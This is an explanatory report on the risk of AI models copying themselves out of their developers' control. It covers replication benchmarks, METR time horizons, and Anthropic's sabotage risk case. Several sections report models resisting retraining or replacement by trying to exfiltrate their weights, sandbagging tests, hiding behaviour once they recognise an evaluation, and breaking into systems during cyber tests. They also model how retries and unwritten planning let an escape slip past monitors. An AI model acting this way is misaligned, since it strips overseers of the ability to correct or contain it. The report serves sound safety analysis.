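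The critics have a stronger case about what Anthropic should have done next. Under the 2023 policy, if a test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write new evaluations and update the policy before resuming training. It had also sketched a harder threshold, at ASL-4, for models that could replicate in the real world. It could have made this a formal threshold, but neither the 2024 policy nor version 3.0 has one. In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to define the evaluations for each new level before it had models at the level below, arguing that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels.

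The threshold OpenAI gave up was demanding, so a bar set too low can't explain its decision either. The Critical grade described a model that could actually survive on its own or escape, not one that showed early signs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, as did the High threshold for autonomy. OpenAI justified the change by arguing that the threat model was immature.

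### Karnofsky's defence of version 3

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of Anthropic's current approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3. He argues that a company should not commit in advance to pausing unilaterally. He expects no frontier developer to slow down significantly because of such a policy, and he thinks a pause by Anthropic in today's political climate would make it look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

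Part of his argument is that a company can enter a "grey zone", where it can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. His example is biology, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, despite a well-resourced trial. A threshold meant to alert the world may therefore stop one company without persuading anyone else. Anthropic gives a similar account, and adds that governments have moved slowly and that the safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for a single company to achieve.

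Karnofsky also thinks that severe consequences distort a company's judgement. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His insider account also supports the critics. Such pressure strengthens the case for softer consequences, but also the case for having someone other than the company judge its models.

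Karnofsky's own account includes evidence that firm thresholds can work. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The policy also pushed the company to limit how much data could leave its network, which would slow any attempt to move the weights. He considers the limit a pretty good bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from more ordinary security work. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

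In a long reply under the post, a commenter calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The commenter reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments, and that they dismissed warnings that the company would abandon commitments it could not meet. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. Both agree that the written policy always allowed revisions. The reply is good evidence that people outside the company had reason to rely on the commitments, but it doesn't show that keeping them would have made anyone safer.

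Neither Karnofsky nor the announcement discusses replication, which had lost its automatic trigger 16 months earlier. He argues against promises to pause, and the thresholds in version 3 mostly require Anthropic to analyse and report on a risk. Anthropic could have added a replication threshold on the same terms. It would then have had to say when a model had become able to copy itself, but would not have had to pause.

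## How is the ability to self-exfiltrate tested?

No developer can safely let a model attempt a real escape, so researchers use substitute tests. In a whole-task trial, an agent attempts a simplified escape from start to finish, usually copying an openly available model. Component tests score the separate skills an escape would need, such as renting a server or getting past monitoring. Evaluators also use general measures of autonomy, especially METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish. These methods all measure ability, so researchers need different tests to find out whether a model would try to escape, and the results of those tests are harder to trust.

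### The early tests

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, ran some of the earliest tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks relevant to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Each agent was a language model with tools for acting on a computer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

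Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in near-future agents. They thought a next generation of models, trained with 100 times the effective computing power, might be capable of it, and they wanted evaluators to test such models partway through training. They also expected further training to make existing models substantially more competent, even if that training had nothing to do with replication.

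OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024) reports that the model failed all 100 trials on end-to-end ARA tasks, although it completed some of the intermediate steps. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. That rate is low for one attempt but more worrying for a model that people run millions of times. A score of zero also gives little idea of how close a model came to succeeding.

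Google DeepMind tried to measure how close failing agents came to succeeding. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models on what they called self-proliferation, which is close to ARA. They divided the tasks into milestones and measured, in bits, how much help an agent needed from a human expert to finish. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 options. An agent that needs two bits of help is much closer to succeeding than one that needs 50, though both might score zero without help. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in self-proliferation or the other areas they tested, but they flagged early warning signs.

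In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that AI systems had passed the "self-replicating red line". They reported that agents built on two openly available models created a separate working copy of themselves in 50% of trials with Llama 3.1 70B and 90% with Qwen2.5 72B. In their 2025 follow-up paper, an agent using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time.

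The dispute is about whether this counts as crossing the line. Air and colleagues point out that the Fudan agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. They didn't have to defeat any security, pay for computers or avoid a shutdown, so the experiments fall well short of ARA as METR defines it. But the agents did copy both their weights and the software around them, and adjusted when they ran into errors. So by 2024, fairly weak public models could manage the last part of an escape. GPT-4o had scored zero a few months earlier, but the contrast probably reflects differences between the tasks more than between the models.

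### From 6% to 81%

The best-known figures on self-replication come from the Palisade Research experiments of May 2026, in which Air and colleagues required models to break into a server before copying themselves onto it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Each target server had one easily exploited flaw and none of the other defenses a real company would normally have.

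Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Six months later, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs and GPT-5.1 in all 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. The samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the change. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. All six models were trying to copy Qwen rather than themselves, so "self-replication" is a loose description of the task.

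These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Including refusals lowers Opus 4.6's rate from 81% to 73% (29 of 40) and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15% (12 of 82). Excluding them makes sense when measuring ability, since a model that refuses may still be able to do the task, but the published rates therefore overstate how often the models produced a copy when asked.

The improvement came mostly from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35. But Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 runs and got a working copy in 2, while Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 and got a working copy in 29. The newer model was better at ordinary systems work, such as transferring a very large file and setting up software on an unfamiliar machine. AI companies train their models to do this work for customers, so they may unintentionally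 improve the models' ability to replicate. Because the break-in was so easy, Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is little evidence of how a model would do against a defended network.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It did this without human help in 2 hours 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. In a larger set of trials, however, a bigger Qwen model made the first copy in only 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. The targets differed at each stage, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. An outside specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described the system as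 "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

An Anthropic study from October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examined a different barrier, the scarcity of suitable chips. It tested models on cheap internet-connected devices. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, although a population of their copies might take days to double.

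The Dispute Index reports that critics objected that the experiments were simplified and that the model directing the work ran on other hardware (*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). Reuters reported that the researchers had also removed some security steps (*AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). These are good reasons to doubt that small models can spread this way today. The study is stronger evidence that a lack of datacentre chips will not always prevent such spread. The study has less bearing on the leading closed models, which are far too large to run on a television box.

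### Testing the parts

Component tests can cover stages that whole-task trials skip, such as getting money. RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two frontier models exceeded 60%. These scores predate all models released in 2026.

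Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to those machines. Opus 4.6's results a few months later suggest that models had become considerably better at copying themselves. UK AISI stresses that its tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in real conditions, where an agent would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

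RepliBench scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Air and colleagues cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it needed to succeed only once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Allowing ten tries is reasonable if an agent can fail without consequences, but much too generous if the first failure sets off an alarm.

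Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) covers the stage when the developer is monitoring the model. Phuong and colleagues wrote five evaluations of stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and the setting it runs in. None of the frontier models they tested had worrying levels of either.

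They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. Their argument depends on the tests being easier than actual scheming. A model that can't deceive a simple monitor in an exercise is unlikely to deceive a better one in practice. Passing an easy test is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, so these tests are most useful while models still fail them.

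### A worked example

To estimate the chance of a whole sequence from the chances of its parts, evaluators have to combine them. The Palisade experiments make a convenient example because Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. The larger Qwen model accepted the task in 47 runs:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Runs that completed it | Success rate | Share of all 47 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
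| Take control of the server | 47 | 30 | 64% | 64% |
| Start a second agent to do the copying | 30 | 15 | 50% | 32% |
| Find the model files | 15 | 12 | 80% | 26% |
| Copy the weights | 12 | 9 | 75% | 19% |
| Get the copy answering requests | 9 | 9 | 100% | 19% |

Multiplying the success rates gives 0.64 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 1.00 ≈ 0.19. This must match the overall rate of 9 successes in 47 runs, because each step's rate counts only the runs that had completed the earlier steps.

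Component tests don't have this property, since each one starts afresh. Suppose an evaluator had measured the same five rates in five separate tests. Even if each rate were perfectly accurate, together they wouldn't determine the chance of completing all five steps. That chance would be the product of the rates if success at one step had no bearing on success at the next. But if the same runs tended to succeed throughout, for instance because everything goes well on a tidy server and badly on a messy one, it could be as high as 50%, the rate for the weakest step. If the runs that did well at one step tended to fail at another, it could be as low as zero.

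Retries can raise the figure a lot. If the agent could try each step a second time with the same chance of success, the 50% step would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²) and the whole sequence about 59% of the time. This assumes that failures are random, but often they aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

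An agent could also retry the whole sequence after failing. With a 19% chance each time, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 65% of the time, provided nobody noticed the failures. If the developer instead detects each failed attempt with probability *d* and then permanently stops the agent, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is *p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. That chance is about 44% if the developer catches 30% of failures, and 21% if it catches 90%. Monitoring that good removes almost all the benefit of retrying, though it doesn't make the first attempt harder.

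Partial human help matters about as much. If a person started the second agent, the step with the lowest success rate, the Qwen model's overall success would double to 38%. If the person also gave the agent access to the server, it would rise to 60%, close to the 70% that Pan and colleagues reported for an agent with direct access. Much of the difference between published replication scores may come from how much the researchers did for the agent.

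None of these experiments tests the first step a closed model would have to take, which is reaching its own weights inside the developer's network. If that step had a 1% chance of success, the 19% would fall to about 0.2%. The step's chance of success could be far higher if a company used the model to manage the servers that hold its weights.

### Time horizon as a proxy

METR's time horizon is not a test of replication. METR gives models software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A simple version of the curve is

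P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of a task, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

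The time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. For comparison, the tasks in Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold would have taken an expert two to eight hours.

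METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for the models. The suite METR (2026) adopted in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on this suite was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often had to guess how long people would take to do them. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

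Results near the top of a suite also depend more on how analysts treat the data. One correction in early 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single value. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend too, but this has not been tested.

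Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed that easier range some time ago, which makes their recent gains more impressive.

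The tasks behind METR's time horizon require many of the same skills as escaping, since both involve long sequences of technical work and recovering from errors. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and nobody working against the agent. Escaping from a monitored company would be closer to messy real work. Models still do worse where success depends on judgement. METR's November tests included asking models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR-style estimates are also much longer than horizons based on real work inside two companies, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long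 as Google's.

The 50% success rate is also arbitrary for this purpose. If the horizon is 27 hours and *b* is set to 1 for illustration, the model would succeed 10% of the time at tasks nine times as long, or 243 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 243-hour figure matters more if an agent can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, and the 16-minute figure matters more if one mistake is enough to expose it.

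### Why inability has become harder to argue

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the dangerous thing. To make this argument about self-exfiltration, an evaluator has to identify a capability that every escape requires and show that the model lacks it. This was easy in 2023, because agents failed most of the tasks they were given. By 2026, models were passing many of the available tests, and a test that a model passes can't be used to show that it is unable to escape.

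Passing these tests doesn't mean that a model can escape. The Palisade servers had no real defences, and UK AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Today's models may well still be unable to get their weights out of a well-guarded company. But evaluators now have to show this with harder tests, which take longer to build and may not stay hard for long. GPT-5 scored zero in the Palisade experiments, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, scored 33%. A time horizon measurement normally takes METR at least one to two weeks, and at the current pace the horizon doubles in less than four months.

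A failed test may also reflect poor preparation. Models do better with well-designed scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and organises its work. UK AISI reports that in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised success on a standard software benchmark by almost 40% over a basic version. Air and colleagues did not tailor their prompts or software to particular open models, or train any model to replicate. In the runs that the Qwen models accepted, most of the late failures came from transfer timeouts or from agents running out of working memory. An evaluator who wants to prove that a model lacks the ability has to do this tailoring and training, since someone else may do it after the model's release.

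A model might also fail a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when researchers tell them to. It tried to detect sandbagging by reading what models wrote and by examining their internal activity. The second method worked well on small models, but both became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from unintended ones. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. This is mildly reassuring, though a model able to sandbag well might not write down its plan.

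### Would a model try?

Tests of inclination put a model in a situation where it could copy itself and record what it does. In most of the published experiments, the researchers also gave it a reason. Air and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.
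- Meinke and colleagues (2024) told frontier models that someone was about to replace them, and some tried to copy their weights to another server.
- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models attempted to replicate.

These experiments show that models can form and act on such a plan without being told to escape. The researchers chose conditions likely to produce this behavior, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The gap between 0.5% and 80% for a single model suggests that a model's inclination to escape depends heavily on circumstances, so a developer can't measure it once and treat it as fixed.

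Good behaviour in these tests is less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would try to escape given a real opportunity. In the developer's test, such a model would recognise the test and behave well 90% of the time, and try to escape the other 10%. A model with no wish to escape would always behave well. A clean result would therefore lower the probability that the model is inclined to escape only from 10% to about 9% (0.09 / 0.99). More tests of the same kind may add little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

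An attempted escape in an artificial setting can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes the scenario for a game or an exercise may do things it would refuse to do in a real situation. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but models are getting better at the kind of reasoning that lets them recognize a test. In a few of the transcripts that UK AISI examined, models had noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently, which AISI could tell because the models wrote it down.

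## How does Anthropic argue that the risk is low, and does the argument hold?

Anthropic's risk reports list "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of several ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The company argues that its models probably have no inclination to escape, that it would probably catch one that tried, and that an escaped copy would probably achieve little. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models it had assessed by August 2026. But much of the argument depends on the models being bad at hiding what they do, and that becomes less certain with each generation.

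### The escape pathway in February 2026

In its February report, Anthropic classed self-exfiltration as a form of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. An escape can therefore count as sabotage even if it harms nobody directly. Anthropic prioritised sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

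Anthropic examined eight pathways. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, either by holding back slightly on all of it or by undermining particular projects. It could leave backdoors in code or poison training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy its weights to an outside server or run hidden copies of itself inside the company. It could also interfere with research at another AI developer or with decisions in a major government.

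Anthropic's general case that Claude Opus 4.6 would do none of this had four parts. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its own training methods gave it little reason to expect dangerous goals. Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behaviour, found none, and Anthropic thought the model could not undermine that assessment. It also thought the model had limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, or to carry out long software projects.

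Anthropic then considered what each pathway would require of the model, and classed self-exfiltration as "low frequency, high complexity". A model would need to succeed only once, but success would take a plan with many steps. Testers can easily miss a rare act, but a complicated one is hard to carry out without leaving traces.

Anthropic gave moderate weight to the model's lack of inclination to escape. More weight would be hard to justify, because a test can easily miss a rare inclination. If a model tried to escape in one session out of a million, for example, a test of 10,000 sessions would have only a 1% chance of including an attempt, while 10 million sessions of ordinary work would include about ten. Ordinary use is therefore much better evidence about a rare inclination than a test is, as long as someone would notice the attempts.

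Monitoring also received moderate weight. Anthropic's monitoring included automated review of completed coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and employees who might notice odd behaviour during their own work. Reviewing a session afterwards is less useful against an escape than against a backdoor, because engineers can still remove a backdoor.

Anthropic thought detection was likely, mainly because it expected Opus 4.6 to reveal its plan in writing and to fail visibly. This was plausible for a model that was capable, but not fully reliable, on tasks that take a specialist hours to complete. But the argument relies on the model's weakness, so it becomes less convincing as models improve.

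The last mitigating factor was that the stakes were limited. Anthropic thought an escaped copy might soon fail and would probably do less harm than sabotage from within. This argument could still hold if the model were good at deception, unlike the points about inclination and detection.

METR reviewed Anthropic's separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, first the 11 February version and then a revision dated 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have helped in places. Clear presentation makes the argument easier to check, but it doesn't settle how much weight each factor deserves.

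### How the rating rose

Anthropic first tried this kind of analysis in October 2025, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for possible future obligations under its own policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Anthropic (2025) was most confident that risk was low for pathways that required a model to work reliably for a long time without anyone noticing, as self-exfiltration does. It was less confident about other pathways.

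METR and a separate team at Anthropic reviewed the pilot. Sam Bowman, one of the pilot's authors, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR disagreed on some details but agreed that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued that the conclusion would apply to future models within a stated scope. That argument depends on new models resembling old ones.

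That resemblance was weaker by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. The gap in ability between this model and Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models. It considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The new model was much more capable, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, and worked with more autonomy, so it could be more dangerous even if it behaved badly less often.

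Anthropic kept self-exfiltration and five other pathways in this report. It left out the two that involve other organisations, because only a small set of customers had access to the model. It also reorganised the argument around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. For any pathway, then,

P(harmful action succeeds) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

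This calculation is most reassuring when each probability estimate rests on separate evidence. Anthropic described its sources as often independent, but for both estimates it used tests of the model's covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without showing it. If those tests understated the model's abilities, both estimates are probably too low.

In the April report, Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways, so Anthropic could not rule out any pathway on the basis of limited access alone. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks at this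 level of ability, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publication, it clarified that it had adversarially tested only one key component of the system that monitors training.

Anthropic still rated the alignment risk "very low" in June. The summary in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, mistakenly gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it.

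Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in a report published on 14 August that covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the higher rating partly reflects how much doubt Anthropic chose to allow for.

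| Report | Main models assessed | Rating for sabotage or misalignment as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

These ratings cover all the pathways together, so the increase in August doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic thought self-exfiltration had become more likely. Model 2 was an internal model that the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and did not plan to release.

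### The August argument, step by step

Anthropic set out its August case as eight numbered claims, two of which deal with risks that the main analysis leaves out. Claim 7 is that the pathways cover the important threats, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately training misalignment into a model. Claim 7 rests mainly on the company having thought hard about what could go wrong, which outsiders can't easily check.

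The main analysis divides misalignment into three types:

- **Known:** Anthropic has already observed the behaviour, such as a model breaking rules to finish a task.
- **Unknown and pervasive:** the model is severely misaligned across a wide range of situations, but Anthropic has not detected it.
- **Unknown and context-dependent:** the model is severely misaligned only in particular situations, which Anthropic has not found.

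For each type, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail. Anthropic rates most of these factors in words:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
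| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Setting the argument out this way makes it much easier to see where a disagreement lies. A reader who thinks that models already misbehave, for instance, agrees with Anthropic on that point, because Anthropic rates the chance as high. But ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied together, so the overall rating is still a judgement.

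Claim 1, which isn't in the table, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control them. Most of the other claims depend on this one. If a model can't undermine oversight, its misbehaviour should leave evidence, so Anthropic can treat a lack of evidence as a reason to think the misbehaviour isn't happening.

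Anthropic reasons this way in Claim 3, on pervasive misalignment. People had used earlier Claude models very widely, and nobody had found severe, pervasive misalignment in them. Mythos 5 and Model 2 were trained similarly, so they probably didn't have it either. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the misalignment was not subtle, although the company became less confident about this evidence after the Hugging Face incident in the summer. It also thought a model was highly unlikely to misbehave after deployment in ways that had never shown up in training, and its alignment assessment had found no sign of pervasive misalignment.

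The case against context-dependent misalignment (Claim 4) is similar but weaker, since behaviour that appears only in unusual situations is harder to find. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. For self-exfiltration, this repeats the February point about complexity.

### Why an escape needs its own claim

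Anthropic argues Claim 5, that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm, separately for reversible and irreversible threats. For most reversible threats, it reasons that a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors, so it would probably notice at least one and could then fix the problem.

This works even if the monitoring is mediocre. If monitors catch one bad action in five, they will catch at least one of 20 such actions almost 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). If a model has been planting backdoors in Anthropic's code, engineers can search for the others once monitors have caught one.

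But self-exfiltration falls under Claim 5.3, on irreversible threats. Detecting a later attempt can't undo a successful escape, so Anthropic has to stop the model before its first success. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and monitors catch one failed attempt in five, after which Anthropic shuts the model down. A model that kept trying would escape before anyone caught it about 21% of the time (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95)), even though the same monitors would almost certainly catch the backdoors.

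Better prevention would help more than better detection. If monitors caught four in five failed attempts, the model would still escape about 6% of the time. If security controls instead cut its chance of success per attempt from 5% to 0.1%, it would escape about 0.5% of the time, even with the weaker monitoring. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that Claim 5.3 depends mostly on what Anthropic calls blocking interventions, which include security around the weights, sandboxes, review of code changes, and classifiers that can stop an action before it takes effect.

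Anthropic argues that self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company are the irreversible threats most likely to arise, and that it would probably contain either one before catastrophic harm occurred. If an escaped copy needed months to find money and computers, people would have time to respond before it caused harm, even if they couldn't recall the weights. That makes Claim 5.3 more plausible, but the claim then covers containing the consequences of an escape as well as preventing one.

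Claim 5.3 is also limited to escapes that arise from Anthropic's own use of its models and from known or context-dependent misalignment. If a model were pervasively misaligned and had a consistent goal of escaping, Claim 6 would apply instead, and there Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. For that case, Anthropic relies mainly on Claim 3, that such a model very probably doesn't exist.

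### If models can hide more than Anthropic thinks

If Claim 1 were wrong, Anthropic would have to be less confident in several safeguards at once. Suppose an escape required three failures: the alignment assessment misses a dangerous inclination, monitoring misses the attempt, and security doesn't block it. If each failed 10% of the time, independently, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and that each safeguard would then fail half the time, still independently. The chance that all three fail rises to about 0.7% (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.125), roughly seven times as high. Almost nine-tenths of that risk comes from the case where Claim 1 is false.

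Claim 1 is only that strong covert capabilities are *unlikely*. That may be as much as the evidence allows, but it limits how low the overall rating can reasonably go. Anthropic lists four limitations of its case. The first is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The others are that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

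METR's June 2026 progress report gives some direct evidence about how much Anthropic's monitoring depends on seeing a model's reasoning. A METR researcher working inside the company played the part of a misaligned model and got past existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes, it says, would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This supports Anthropic's argument for models that have to plan in writing, but the safeguard would lose much of its value against a model that could plan an escape without writing the plan down.

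The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic will have a harder time making Claim 1 about the successors to the models it assessed in August, though the report doesn't refute the claim for those models.

Even a model without covert capabilities may escape notice because nobody looks in the right place. In January 2026, one of the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company therefore didn't know about this relevant case in February, when it argued that it had seen no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6.

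The incident came from a test environment that an outside partner built, so it isn't a fair sample of how well Anthropic monitors its own internal use. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four break-ins and nothing else of similar or greater severity. That search is good evidence that such events were rare, but it came months after the earliest of them, which would be too late to stop an escape.

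### The problem of evaluation awareness

In its March review, METR (2026) doubted how far Anthropic could rely on its alignment assessment, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them. This doubt applies directly to the evidence that the model had no inclination to escape.

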